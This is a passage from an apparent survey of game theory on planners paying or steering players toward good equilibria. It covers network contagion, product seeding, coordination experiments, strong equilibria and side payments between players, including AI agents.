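They tested the method on a stag hunt in which each player gets 1 if both hunt a stag and 0.6 if both hunt hares. If only one hunts a hare, that player gets 0.7 and the other gets nothing. In 20 runs, the players began to follow the recommendations after the first few updates. The recommendations took longer to settle on hunting the stag, because the planner was still computing which outcome was best. In ten runs of two-player Kuhn poker, payments, departures and the planner's shortfall all declined over 50,000 steering rounds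 after an initial phase.

The method may be slow in large games, since the planner has to test every combination of strategies that can reach a given decision, and the number can grow exponentially with the size of the game. It also needs players who learn separately in each context. The planner labels every round, and a player who sees a new label has to start learning afresh. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* relies on a similar assumption when there are several players. Without this assumption, a player could build up a surplus in early rounds and then ignore the planner's offers for a long time without regret. Yorulmaz and Başar call weakening it an important direction for further research.

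## Product adoption: whom to pay, and for how long

A planner who wants everyone to adopt the same product may have to pay some users, either temporarily or indefinitely. If users would all stay once they were there together, but nobody wants to be among the first to switch, the planner has to pay only until enough users have switched. If some users would leave even if everyone else stayed, the planner has to keep paying them for as long as it wants them there. Anshelevich and Sekar study this second kind of payment. The same distinction determines whether payments to learning agents can shrink towards zero.

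### Ten firms with ten products

Suppose each of ten firms has its own product, which is worth 3.5 a month to that firm and nothing to the others. Each firm also gets 1 a month for every other firm using the same product. If every firm uses its own product, they get 35 in total. If they all use firm 1's product, firm 1 gets 12.5 and the others get 9 each, for a total of 93.5. Both outcomes are stable. If all ten use firm 1's product and one of the other nine goes back to its own, its payoff falls from 9 to 3.5. If every firm uses its own product and one switches to another firm's, its payoff falls from 3.5 to 1.

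The planner can start from the bad outcome and persuade one firm a month to join firm 1. Every firm that has joined needs just enough to bring it above the 3.5 it could get from its own product:

| Month | Firms on firm 1's product | Each recruit gets from the product | Payment per recruit | Total payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
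| 4 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The planner spends just over 7 in all. From the fourth month, firms join without payment and the early recruits have no reason to leave.

Recruiting several firms at once is cheaper, because they immediately benefit from each other. If two firms join together and a third follows a month later, the planner pays 3 in the first month and 1.5 in the second. If three join together, each gets 3 from the product, so the planner pays just over 0.5 to each, or about 1.5 in total, for a single month. Four firms that join together need no payment.

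Firms will accept these lower amounts only if they trust each other to switch. A firm that agrees to join for 0.5 would lose 2 if only it and firm 1 adopted the product. The planner can remove this risk by guaranteeing each of the three recruits a total of just over 3.5, whatever the other two do. It then owes 2.5 if one recruit joins, 3 if two join and 1.5 if all three do. Joining is always the better choice for each recruit, so the planner should end up paying 1.5, and at most 3.

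These figures are for firms that look only at the current month. Without payment, the first recruit in the table would lose 4.5 over three months, but once all ten firms share a product, it gains 5.5 every month. A patient firm that expected the others to follow would join for free.

If each firm's own product is worth 9.2 instead of 3.5, sharing firm 1's product is still the best outcome, with a total of 99.2 compared with 92 when each firm uses its own. But nine firms get 9 from sharing and could get 9.2 by leaving, so the planner has to pay them a total of 1.8 every month, which adds up to 216 over ten years. Recruiting one firm a month would also be expensive, at 129 over the first nine months, because every recruit would need support at every stage.

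Before paying anyone, a planner should therefore check whether any user would leave if everybody had already switched. If so, the planner may still be able to stop paying when leaving takes money or effort. In the second version of the example, leaving would raise a firm's payoff by only 2.2%, so a little inertia would keep it from leaving.

### Spreading through a network

Among the ten firms, only the number of adopters matters, since every firm gains equally from matching any other. When users care only about certain partners, the planner also has to consider where the adopters are. Morris (2000), in *Contagion*, examined how a new product can spread in an infinite population in which each player has a limited number of neighbours. Suppose a match is worth a on the old product and b on the new one, and a player uses the same product with all its neighbours. If a share x of them has the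 new product, the player is willing to switch when

b·x ≥ a·(1 − x), or x ≥ q, where q = a/(a + b).

If a = 2 and b = 3, for instance, q is 0.4.

Morris defines the contagion threshold of a network as the largest q at which the new product can spread from some finite group to everybody. He calculates it for several networks:

| Network | Contagion threshold |
|---|---|
| Line, with two neighbours each | 1/2 |
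| Square grid, with four neighbours each | 1/4 |
| Square grid including diagonals, with eight neighbours each | 3/8 |
| Hierarchy, with m subordinates each | 1/(m + 1) |

With q = 0.4, the product spreads along the line from any two adjacent adopters, because the next player on each side already has half of its neighbours using it. It cannot take over either of the grids from a finite group. On the simple grid, every player beyond a straight line drawn past the last adopter has at least three quarters of its neighbours on that same side. None of them switches, because a player keeps the old product as long as more than 60% of its neighbours do. In general, a group resists the new product if every member has more than a fraction 1 − q of its neighbours inside the group. Morris calls such groups cohesive and proves that they are the only obstacle to contagion.

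No network has a contagion threshold above 1/2. If every new adopter needed more than half of its neighbours to have adopted already, each adoption would reduce the number of links between adopters and non-adopters. A finite initial group has only finitely many such links, so the process would have to stop. A planner therefore cannot rely on contagion from a small group to spread a product that is worth less per match than the old one.

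Morris also proves that the contagion threshold stays the same if adopters can never go back to the old product. Paying the initial group forever would keep its members from going back. This may let the planner start with a smaller group, but it cannot spread a product that no finite group could spread without permanent payments.

Where contagion would stall, a planner can keep it going by paying a few more players at the edge. Take the simple grid with a = 2 and b = 3, where a player switches once two of its four neighbours have done so. A square block of adopters is stable but doesn't grow, because each player just outside it has only one adopting neighbour and would get 3 from the new product but 6 from the old one. If the planner pays one of these players just over 3 to switch, the players on either side of it along the edge then have two adopting neighbours each and switch without payment.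 The rest of the row follows in turn, and the planner can stop paying the first player.

Growing a block from 2 by 2 players to 100 by 100 takes 196 of these payments, which total about 590. The block then has 10,000 players, and all except those on its border get 12 per period instead of 8. Paying the same number of isolated players, each surrounded by users of the old product, would be much less effective because they would attract no other adopters.

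Random early adoption can have the same effect as these payments. Morris considers the case where each player independently starts with the new product with some small probability. He cites a result by Lee and Valentinyi which suggests that the threshold on the simple grid would then rise from 1/4 to 1/2. An infinite grid contains some large blocks of adopters by chance, and scattered adopters along the edges of these blocks allow the blocks to grow.

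Contagion may also leave both products in use. Morris shows that the two products can coexist in equilibrium whenever q lies between the contagion threshold and one minus that threshold, provided that the number of players within k steps of any group grows slower than exponentially with k. On the simple grid, q can lie anywhere between 1/4 and 3/4.

### Free copies for early users

A seller usually wants to maximise revenue rather than welfare, but it can have the same reason to favour early users. *Optimal Marketing Strategies over Social Networks* (Hartline, Mirrokni and Sundararajan, 2008) mentions the maker of the TiVo video recorder, which initially gave its product to a few video enthusiasts. In the paper's model, a seller approaches buyers one at a time and offers each a price, and extra copies cost nothing to produce. A buyer's value for the product depends on who already owns it,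 and the seller knows only how likely different values are.

In one of their examples, if k people own the product, the next buyer's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and k + 1. A seller with a single buyer should charge 0.5. With two buyers, a sale to the first raises the expected revenue from the second from 0.25 to 0.5. If the seller charges the first buyer p, its total expected revenue is

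(1 − p)·(p + 0.5) + p·0.25,

which is highest at p = 0.375. Repeating this calculation for more buyers gives:

| Number of buyers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best price for the first buyer | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0 |

With six buyers, the seller should already give the first copy away.

When buyers influence each other in different ways, the order of the offers matters too. Hartline and his co-authors prove that finding the best order is NP-hard, even if the seller knows every buyer's value exactly. They propose a simpler strategy called influence-and-exploit. The seller gives free copies to a chosen set of buyers, then visits the others in random order and charges each the price that maximizes immediate revenue from that buyer.

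This strategy can earn at least a quarter of the highest possible revenue, provided that each additional owner raises the revenue from a buyer by less than the one before. In the proof, the seller tosses a coin for each buyer to decide who gets the product free. On average, half of the buyers remain to be charged, and because of the diminishing returns, each of them yields at least half as much as if everyone else owned the product. The guarantee rises to two thirds if any two buyers influence each other equally and their influences add up, and to 94% in the example above. Hartline and colleagues improve on coin tossing by adding or removing one free recipient at a time as long as revenue rises. The resulting set earns at least a third as much as the best possible set.

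Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos (2015) study a planner who wants as many users as possible and can choose a fixed number of people to start with. They prove that, in several classes of models, picking people one at a time, always adding the person who increases adoption most, achieves at least 63% of the best possible result. This guarantee also relies on diminishing returns, which the ten-firm example lacks. In that example, the first two firms recruited bring in no others, while the third brings in six more. A planner who could pay only two firms would therefore achieve no lasting adoption.

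A free copy is a one-off payment because the recipient keeps it. If the product were a subscription, early users could cancel, and the seller would have to offer them a discount until enough others had joined.

### Campaigns that only some users follow

A planner without money can still recommend a product, but some users will ignore the advice, and others may follow it only for a while. Balcan, Blum and Mansour, in *Improved Equilibria via Public Service Advertising*, study such a campaign in four steps:

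1. The planner recommends an action to every player.
2. Each player follows the recommendation with probability α, independently of the others.
3. The remaining players settle on an equilibrium among themselves, taking the followers' actions as given.
4. The followers stop following, and all players make best responses until they reach an equilibrium of the whole game.

The number of followers the planner needs depends on the game. In a consensus game, players choose between two products and lose 1 for each partner who uses the other one. If everyone has many partners, the campaign succeeds when α is above 1/2 and can fail completely when it is below. For example, suppose one community of 4,000 people uses a red product and another of the same size uses a blue one. Each person has links to everyone else in their own community and to 100 people in the other. The planner recommends red. If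 40% of the blue community follow, about 41% of the partners of those who ignored the advice use red, so they stay with blue and the followers soon return to it. If 60% follow, about 61% of those partners use red, so everyone switches to red and nobody wants to go back when the campaign ends.

"Many partners" here means that the number of partners grows faster than the logarithm of the number of players. In a network of small separate groups, a few groups will have no followers, so some of the loss remains for any α below 1.

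Among the ten firms, a campaign needs fewer followers. If each of the nine other firms tries firm 1's product for a month with probability 1/2, there is a 91% chance that at least three of them try it. The rest can then join one at a time, each gaining immediately.

Cost sharing is even more forgiving, because a few followers are enough to make the recommended option affordable. Suppose 100 travellers could share a link that costs 100, for 1 each, but only ten follow the advice to use it. Anyone else can then join for about 9. Balcan and colleagues prove that the expected cost after the campaign is at most the optimum times a factor proportional to (log n)/α, where n is the number of players. *Near Optimality in Covering and Packing Games* (2011) applies the same advertising model to other classes of games and finds that reaching a small constant fraction of the players is enough in those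 games too.

At the other extreme, the advice can fail when only two players ignore it. Suppose each of several jobs runs almost instantly on its own machine but takes an hour on any other, and jobs 1 and 2 are on each other's machines. If only one of them moved to its own machine, it would share that machine with the other and still wait an hour. So both stay where they are, even if every other job is on its own machine.

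The planner needs fewer followers if it can choose them. In a consensus game, a chosen group is sufficient if everyone outside it has more than half of their partners in it. Balcan and colleagues show that if each player has an odd number of partners, some group of at most half the players meets this condition. They take an equilibrium of the max-cut game, which is easy to find here because all links have the same weight. In this equilibrium, every player has most of their partners on the opposite side, so the smaller side can be the chosen group.

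If some players have an even number of partners, the proof by Balcan and colleagues guarantees only that persuading some group of at most 23/27 (about 85%) of the players is enough. Many networks need far fewer. If one hub is the only partner of all the other players, for instance, the planner has to persuade only the hub.

### What people do in experiments

The models assume that users switch as soon as switching pays. Experiments suggest that fear of what others might do can undo a good outcome that is already stable. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, tested groups of 14 to 16 students in what economists call a weakest-link game. In each round, every student chose an effort from 1 to 7 and earned

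$0.60 + $0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − $0.10 × (own effort).

Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. Any outcome in which everyone chooses the same effort is an equilibrium. But a student who chose 7 while someone else chose 1 earned only $0.10.

Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, summarizes what happened in three successive parts of the experiment:

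| Cost per unit of effort | Result |
|---|---|
| $0.10 | 72% of students reached effort 1 within ten rounds |
| Nothing | 84% chose effort 7 at once, and 96% reached it by the fifth round |
| $0.10 again | 84% reached effort 1 within five rounds |

The middle part amounts to a subsidy of up to $0.70 per student in each round. It worked almost perfectly while it lasted, but its effect disappeared soon after the subsidy ended. A student who expected everyone else to choose 7 would have lost money by choosing anything lower, so the effect's disappearance was not due to instability in the best outcome.

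Crawford attributes the collapse to strategic uncertainty. Students had to believe that 7 was the right choice and that this was obvious to everyone else. Suppose each of the others chooses either 7 or 1. Choosing 7 is then worthwhile only if the probability that all of them choose 7 is at least one half. A student with one partner needs to be at least 50% sure that the partner will choose 7, while a student with 14 others who decide independently needs to be more than 95% sure that each will.

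Halving the cost of effort would lower the confidence members need in each other only from 95% to 91% in a group of 15, but from 79% to 63% in a group of four. A partial subsidy should therefore help small groups more. Di Girolamo (2015) found that groups of three coordinate more easily than groups of six in a similar ten-round game.

Large groups can hold on to an outcome when no single member can spoil it. In another experiment that Crawford describes, students in groups of nine earned more when the median effort was high and lost money for choosing an effort far from the median. These groups quickly settled on the median of their first round and stayed there. Product adoption usually resembles this game more than the weakest-link game, because one user who leaves reduces the others' benefit only slightly. For example, if five of the ten firms sharing a product left by mistake, the other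 five would still have no reason to follow.

In *A Change Would Do You Good*, Brandts and Cooper (2006) tested whether financial incentives could get groups out of a bad outcome. Groups of four subjects played a weakest-link game as employees of a firm. At first, the reward for coordinating was low and groups typically performed badly. Brandts and Cooper then raised the reward by different amounts. Coordination improved, but large increases had no more effect than small ones. When they later reduced the reward for groups that had reached a higher effort, behaviour hardly changed.

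These results suggest that the change itself can matter more than its size, perhaps because it gives everyone a reason to try again at the same time. They also show that a temporary payment can have a lasting effect on people, at least in small groups. In the larger groups studied by van Huyck and colleagues, even a subsidy that covered the whole cost of effort had no lasting effect.

A planner can't tell how long it would have to pay a group from the number of rounds the group has spent at a bad outcome. Al-Ubaydli points out, in a study of stag hunts with many players, that a group may repeat a bad outcome for reasons other than its history. For example, its members may be unusually averse to risk and so choose the safe option in every round. A one-off payment can move a group away from a bad outcome that persists because of its history, but it doesn't change the members' attitude to risk,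 so a risk-averse group may need continuing payments even when the best outcome is an equilibrium.

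## Group formation: joint departures and complementary skills

Friends may leave an outcome together even when no player would leave it individually. Suppose two friends and their manager all work on project 1. Each friend gets 1 from project 1 or 3 from project 2, plus 5 if the two friends work together. The manager gets 25 from project 1, nothing from project 2, and 10 from working with each friend. The friends gain nothing from working with the manager.

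Total welfare is 57, the highest possible. A friend who left alone would see their payoff fall from 6 to 3, so this is a Nash equilibrium and needs no payments. But if both friends move to project 2, each still has the other's company and gets 8, but total welfare falls to 41. The planner can prevent this by paying 2 to just one of them, because the other has no reason to leave alone.

Anshelevich and Sekar therefore also study stability against groups. An outcome is an α-approximate strong equilibrium if no group of any size can change strategies together and multiply every member's utility by more than α. With α = 1, it is a strong equilibrium. In the example, the two friends can switch together and each multiply their utility by 8/6, so the outcome with everyone on project 1 is a 1.33-approximate strong equilibrium.

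*Approximate Strong Equilibrium in Job Scheduling Games* (Feldman and Tamir, 2009) showed that in some scheduling games, groups can gain only a limited amount by leaving a Nash equilibrium together. The social coordination game has no such limit. In the location game, when each of the ten firms is in its own favourite place, nine of them can join the tenth and raise their payoffs from 1 to 9. With more firms, the factor would be larger.

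Rahn and Schäfer give an efficient test for whether any group of players can profitably leave together. The test considers one strategy at a time, so a planner does not have to check every possible group, of which ten players can form 1,023. Suppose everyone who is not using the strategy switches to it. Anyone whose payoff would not rise by more than a factor of α drops out, which may cause others to drop out too. Nobody drops out wrongly, because a smaller group would give them even fewer others to coordinate with. Any players who remain can profitably leave together. If nobody remains for any strategy, the outcome passes the test.

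Rahn and Schäfer prove that checking that no group of at most k players can leave is coNP-complete. This means that a group that can leave is easy to verify but may be very hard to find. In their proof, finding one requires finding k players who are all linked to each other.

### Two strategies are safe, three are not

With two strategies, a strong equilibrium always exists. Anshelevich and Sekar start with everyone on strategy 1 and let groups leave for strategy 2 as long as every member gains. Once no such group remains, no group can gain by returning to strategy 1 either. Suppose some players did return, and consider one of the first among them to have left. Everyone it would meet on strategy 1 was also there just before it left, so it would get no more than it got then, which is less than it gets now. Players also cannot gain by moving in both directions at once, since those moving one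 way would do at least as well if the others stayed where they were.

With three strategies, a strong equilibrium may not exist, even if all pairs split their gains equally. Anshelevich and Sekar show this with a five-player game. In every Nash equilibrium, two players on different strategies can both gain by moving to the third. Players 1 and 3 can gain by moving together to strategy 3 whenever player 2 is not on strategy 1. In one outcome where player 2 is on strategy 1, players 2 and 5 can both gain by moving to strategy 2. In the remaining outcomes, some player can gain by moving alone.

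Three players are enough if one adapts a triangle that Rahn and Schäfer use. Number the players and strategies from 1 to 3 in a cycle. Player j gets 6 from strategy j, 5 from strategy j+1 and nothing from the remaining one. Each player also gets 2 for every other player on the same strategy. Nobody chooses the strategy they value at nothing, since it pays at most 4. In every Nash equilibrium, two players match and the third is alone, but the third player can always win over one of the other two:

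| Strategies of players 1, 2, 3 | Payoffs | Joint move that benefits both movers |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 3 | 7, 8, 6 | Players 1 and 3 move to strategy 1 |
| 1, 2, 1 | 8, 6, 7 | Players 2 and 3 move to strategy 3 |
| 1, 3, 3 | 6, 7, 8 | Players 1 and 2 move to strategy 2 |

The last move restores the first row. A planner can end the cycle with a payment of 2. If everyone chooses strategy 1, welfare is 23, the highest possible, and the players get 10, 4 and 9. Only player 2 would gain by switching, because it could get 6 from strategy 2. Paying player 2 the difference to stay also deters every group, because players 1 and 3 cannot both improve on their payoffs of 10 and 9.

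In some games, outcomes are stable only against joint moves by groups up to a certain size. Apt and colleagues describe an eight-player game in which one outcome is stable against joint moves by any group of up to four players, but no outcome is stable against every group of five.

### A factor of two against any group

Anshelevich and Sekar prove that a 2-approximate strong equilibrium always exists in the social coordination game, no matter how unequally partners share. Their one-shot algorithm finds one when the threshold α is 1, which means that players leave the starting strategy k₀ for any gain.

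- Suppose some members of the group left k₀ during the algorithm. Let i be the first of them to leave, and let v be its payoff just after the move. At that moment, k₀ and every other strategy offered i at most v. The other members of the group were all still on k₀. So everyone i could meet on a new strategy was then either on that strategy or on k₀, and i can now get at most v + v = 2v. Since nobody has left i's strategy, it already gets at least v.
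- Suppose all members of the group stayed on k₀. None of them could gain by moving alone. If they move together, each also keeps the company of the other members, but this is worth at most its current payoff. So its payoff at most doubles.

For other thresholds, the same proof gives a factor of 1 + α. The best threshold against single departures is therefore not the best against groups:

| Threshold α | Factor against single players | Factor against groups |
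|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.618 | 1.618 | 2.618 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |

If partners split equally, a threshold of 1 still guarantees at least a third of the optimal welfare. This is because the earlier bounds guarantee all of F (from tastes) or half of J (from joint benefits), whichever is larger, and OPT is at most F + J.

With equal splitting, the welfare optimum is a 2-approximate strong equilibrium, although it may be hard to find. Rahn and Schäfer prove that welfare rises whenever a joint move more than doubles every member's payoff. The group gains more than its old total payoff. Because each pair splits equally, outsiders lose at most what the members used to get from working with them, which is no more than that total. Welfare cannot rise at the optimum, so no such move exists there. If partners share unequally, outsiders can lose up to γ times as much, and the same argument gives a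 factor of 1 + γ.

It is unclear whether 2 is the smallest factor that always works in the social coordination game. The factor cannot be below √2, because some games have no outcome more stable than that, even against single players. Rahn and Schäfer's triangle shows that when players have restricted options, a factor below 1.618 can be impossible even if only pairs can leave together.

### Stronger ties instead of payments

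A planner can also make groups more stable by strengthening the ties within them, for example by giving colleagues who have never worked together a reason to do so. Anshelevich and Sekar analyse this for games that satisfy the correlated coordination condition. If players i and j have a tie and join the same group, i gets a_i·b_j, where b_j measures how valuable j is as a companion and a_i measures how much i benefits from company. Without a tie, i normally gets nothing from j, but the planner raises this to ω·a_i·b_j, where ω is between ½ and 1.

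Some pairs of players conflict and can never be in the same group, a feature Anshelevich and Sekar take from a model of gossip networks. Without conflicts, the result would be trivial, because players in this version gain only from companions, so everyone could get their highest payoff by joining a single group.

With the stronger ties, a 1/ω-approximate strong equilibrium always exists. The proof ranks outcomes by the weights of their groups, where a group's weight is the sum of its members' values b_j. To compare two outcomes, look first at the heaviest group in each, then at the second heaviest if these are equal, and so on, as in a dictionary. Let s* be an outcome that ranks highest, and suppose that some players leave their groups in s*:

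1. Let W be the weight of the heaviest group that loses a member, and let i be a player who leaves it.
2. Player i's new group weighs at most W. All groups that were heavier than W keep their members. If i's new group weighed more than W, either one of these groups would have grown or there would be one more of them. The new outcome would then rank above s*, which is impossible.
3. In the new group, i gets at most a_i·(W − b_i), even if it has ties to everyone there.
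4. In s*, i got at least ω·a_i·(W − b_i), even if it had no ties in its old group.

So player i improves by a factor of at most 1/ω. For ω = 0.8 the factor is 1.25, and for ω = 1 the outcome is an exact strong equilibrium. For ω = ½ the factor is 2, which the one-shot algorithm achieves without stronger ties if there are no conflicts.

The proof doesn't give an efficient way to find s*. If there are enough groups to choose from, the heaviest group in s* is the heaviest set of players without a conflict, and finding such a set is NP-hard. The extra benefits can also be large. In a group of ten equally valuable players, each with ties to four others, setting ω to 0.8 doubles every player's payoff.

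### Hedonic games

In hedonic games, players care only about who is in their group. The type closest to the social coordination game is additively separable, meaning that each player assigns a value to every other player and adds up the values of its companions. *Stability in Random Hedonic Games* (2024) describes this as a directed network with weighted links. If none of the weights are negative, everyone is happiest in one big group. Players therefore separate because they dislike each other, rather than because their private tastes differ, as in the social coordination game.

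An outcome of a hedonic game is core-stable if no set of players can form a new group in which all of them are better off. In the social coordination game, players who leave together can also join an existing group, whose members cannot refuse them and are never worse off when they join.

Stability is harder to check when players can dislike each other. Rahn and Schäfer's test for joint departures works only because an extra member never makes anyone in a group worse off. *Solving Four Open Problems about Core Stability in Altruistic Hedonic Games* (2025) completes the proof that checking core stability is coNP-complete in games where players also care how satisfied their friends are. It is still not known how hard it is to decide whether a core-stable outcome exists in these games.

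Some restrictions on preferences guarantee that a stable outcome exists. Aziz and Brandl (2012) prove this in *Existence of Stability in Hedonic Coalition Formation Games* for several notions of stability, when players judge a group mainly by its best part (optimists) or mainly by its worst part (pessimists).

*General Matching Games* (2025) relaxes stability itself by defining core stability up to a fixed tolerance ε, in a model that includes hedonic games. It also considers additively separable games and roommate problems, with the aim of finding practical algorithms.

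*Stability in Online Assignment Games* (2025) uses a ratio instead, for games in which pairs create value and divide it. In the κ-approximate core, every possible pair already gets at least a fraction κ of the value it could create. The paper contrasts this with an index of the stability of the outcome as a whole, which can be high even when some players have a strong reason to leave. If one pair creates a value of 10^10 and nobody else is matched, the index is close to 1, although the outcome is in the κ-approximate core only for κ = 0.

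### Keeping a coalition together when members can share

In a strong equilibrium, a group stays if at least one member would not gain by leaving. If members can pay each other, the group leaves whenever its total payoff would rise, because those who gain can compensate those who lose. *Strong Price of Anarchy and Coalitional Dynamics* (2013) points out that stability is then a stricter requirement.

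The cost of stability is the smallest outside payment that keeps a coalition together under these conditions. It is 0.5 in the earlier example from Bachrach and colleagues, where three players earn 1 together but any two could earn 1 without the third.

A coalition needs no outside payment if one player is indispensable. The others cannot earn anything without this player, so the coalition is stable if this player takes everything. Bachrach and colleagues show that such a division is always stable when a coalition either succeeds completely or earns nothing.

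In games of this kind, a tolerance of ε per member has the same effect as paying each member ε. If the three players divide their 1 equally, each pair has 2/3 and could earn 1 by leaving. The pair stays only if each member is willing to forgo 1/6, and three times 1/6 is the outside payment of 0.5. *Formalizing Cooperation and Competition* (2026) proves a similar result for a class of cost-sharing games. In its example, two participants could each act alone at a cost of 4, but together they have to cover 9. They stay together if they receive a subsidy of 1, or if each accepts an extra cost of ½. Tolerance and payments have no such fixed relationship in the social coordination game, because its stability factors are ratios and departing players cannot share their gains.

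### When a team is worth more than its parts

A designer and an engineer may be able to launch a product together that neither could launch alone. The social coordination game cannot represent this, because gains add up partner by partner. Anshelevich and Sekar also study a general version in which a group's welfare can depend in any way on its members and its project, and the members divide this welfare among themselves.

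In this version, approximate equilibria can fail to exist for any stability factor. The example resembles the earlier three-player game without an equilibrium. Player j's home is strategy j and its partner is player j+1. For any number c above 1, the payoffs are:

| Player j's strategy | With its partner | Without its partner |
|---|---|---|
| j (home) | c³ | c² |
| j+1 | c³ | c |
| j+2 | at most c | 0 |

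A player on strategy j+2 gets at most c and could get at least c² at home. Suppose no player is on that strategy. If a player and its partner are both at their own homes, the player can raise its payoff from c² to c³ by joining its partner. If both are away, the player can raise its payoff from c to c² by going home. As before, home and away cannot alternate around a ring of three, so one of these cases must occur. In every outcome, therefore, some player can improve its payoff by a factor of at least c, which can be arbitrarily large.

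The example depends on inconsistent sharing as well as complementary skills. Anshelevich and Sekar extend the correlated coordination condition to teams that earn a benefit only if all their members choose the same strategy. If members always divide these benefits in proportion to fixed weights, a similar potential function guarantees an equilibrium. *Individual and Group Stability in Neutral Restrictions of Hedonic Games* (Suksompong, 2018) proves a related result for hedonic games in which each team is worth the same to all its members.

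But an equilibrium of such a game can have zero welfare. Suppose four specialists earn 400 if they all work on the same one of two projects, and nothing otherwise. If two of them are on each project, nobody gains by moving alone. Without complementary skills, every equilibrium with two strategies has at least half of the optimal welfare. In the example, the planner can reach the optimum by paying one specialist a cent to switch projects, because the one left behind will then follow without payment.

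Anshelevich and Sekar also consider games in which the excess is limited. For some number r ≥ 1, any two sets of companions S and T satisfy

u_i(S ∪ T) ≤ r·(u_i(S) + u_i(T)).

If a designer alone is worth 10 to a programmer, an engineer alone is also worth 10, and both together are worth 60, then r must be at least 3. No finite r works for the four specialists, because companions who are worth nothing separately become valuable together.

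The one-shot algorithm still works in these games, provided that players never lose when somebody joins them. The earlier proof changes in only one place. If a player left k₀ and had a payoff of v just after the move, another strategy can later offer it up to r·(v + v/α), instead of v + v/α. The limits for players who leave and players who stay are equal when α = r·(1 + 1/α), which gives

α = (r + √(r(r + 4)))/2.

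This is always less than r + 1. The proof for groups changes in the same way, so a threshold of 1 gives a 2r-approximate strong equilibrium.

Anshelevich and Sekar leave open whether the factor for single departures has to grow in proportion to r. A version of the three-player game gives a lower bound of √(2r). Player j gets √(2r) from its home and 1 from strategy j+1. Its partner's company alone is also worth 1, but strategy j+1 and the partner's company together are worth 2r, which is r times the sum of their separate values. Joining a partner who is at home then raises a player's payoff from √(2r) to 2r, and going home when the partner is away raises it from 1 to √(2r). Each move improves the payoff by a factor of √(2r), so no outcome of this game has a smaller stability factor.

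| Limit on the excess, r | Factor the one-shot algorithm guarantees | No algorithm can guarantee less than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.618 | 1.414 |
| 2 | 2.73 | 2 |
| 3 | 3.79 | 2.45 |
| 10 | 10.92 | 4.47 |

For r = 1 and three strategies, the lower limit is exact because Anshelevich and Sekar's algorithm for three strategies reaches it. For larger r, the one-shot guarantee is not known to be the best possible, and the gap between it and the lower limit widens because the limit grows only with the square root of r.

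## Players who pay each other, including AI agents

In the four-firm game, a planner can keep everyone on firm 2's format for a payment of 2, but the firms could also raise this money themselves. Firm 1 gets 11 when each firm uses its own format and 30 when they all share firm 2's, so it could pay 1 each to firms 3 and 4 and still have 28. The social coordination game has no way to transfer benefits between players, so the firms would need one, such as money that they all value equally.

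Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos (2024), in *Games with Payments between Learning Agents*, work out when a single player profits from paying the others. Suppose player i wants to replace outcome x with outcome y. Every other player j must end up with at least what its best response to y would give it, so player i can keep

u(y) − Σ max_k u_j(k, y_−j),

where the sum runs over the other players. Paying is worthwhile if this amount is larger than u_i(x). Applied to some of the earlier games, with y as the optimum, the formula gives:

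| Game and payer | Payoff at the equilibrium | Payoff after paying for the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Four firms, firm 1 pays | 11 | 28 |
| Four firms, firm 2 pays | 11 | 19 |
| Four firms, firm 3 pays | 11 | 9 |
| Formats A and B, firm 2 pays | 6 | 7 |
| Ten players, player 1 pays | 100 | 991 |
| 101 players, gain of 1.1 per match, player 1 pays | 1.1 | 11 |

In the last game, an outside planner would have to raise 99 to increase welfare by only 9.9. Player 1 can pay the 99 from its own matches, which are worth 110 at the optimum. It also keeps the whole gain, since the other players end up with what they had before.

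In the four-firm game, firms 1 and 2 would both profit from paying, so each has a reason to wait for the other to pay. In other games, no player gains by paying alone. Suppose three players each have 1 and decide whether to put it into a common project, which multiplies the contributions by 1.5 and splits the result equally among all three. If all contribute, each gets 1.5, and if none do, each keeps 1. A player who holds back while the other two contribute gets 2. To make the other two contribute, a player would have to pay each of them 0.5, raising their payoffs from 1.5 to 2. That would leave the paying player with 0.5, less than the 1 it keeps if nobody contributes.

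These players could instead agree in advance to give each other a share of what they earn. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, ask how much of its own reward each player can keep if the agreement is to make the best outcome dominant. In the three-player project, each can keep half and give a quarter to each of the other two. With 100 players and the same return of 1.5, each could keep only 1.5%, because almost all of the benefit from a contribution goes to others. Willis and colleagues show that whether this problem arises in a large group depends on how the players affect each other and who may transfer rewards to whom.

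### Promises that tie a player's own hands

Players who can pay each other for better outcomes do not always reach an efficient one. Jackson and Wilkie (2005), in *Endogenous games and mechanisms*, found this even when players can make binding offers of payments before the game, have complete information and face no cost of contracting.

Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, illustrate the problem with a version of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. The table gives player 1's payoff first:

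| | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 swerves | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| Player 1 goes straight | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

Total welfare is highest, at 3, when player 1 swerves and player 2 goes straight. But suppose player 1 commits to pay player 2 20 units only if this outcome occurs. The payoffs there become −19 for player 1 and 22 for player 2, so going straight is now better for player 1 whatever player 2 does. Player 2 can work this out and swerves. Player 1 never has to pay and gets 2 instead of 1, while total welfare is 2 instead of 3.

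The planner in k-implementation also promises large sums that it never has to pay, but it does so to bring about the best outcome. Player 1 uses its promise to make its preferred outcome the only rational one. Player 2 could do the same by promising to pay 20 if it swerves and player 1 goes straight. If both made their promises at once, going straight would be dominant for both, and they would crash.

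*Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) studies games where only one player, the leader, can make commitments. The leader commits to both a strategy and a set of payments before the others choose. Finding the leader's best commitment is easy in some versions and NP-hard in others. If the leader can also send the others signals that depend on its action, an efficient algorithm can find it for any number of players.

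Payments can also leave the recipient worse off. In another example from Geffner and colleagues, two players choose between A and B:

| | Player 2 chooses A | Player 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses A | 0, 0 | −2, −2 |
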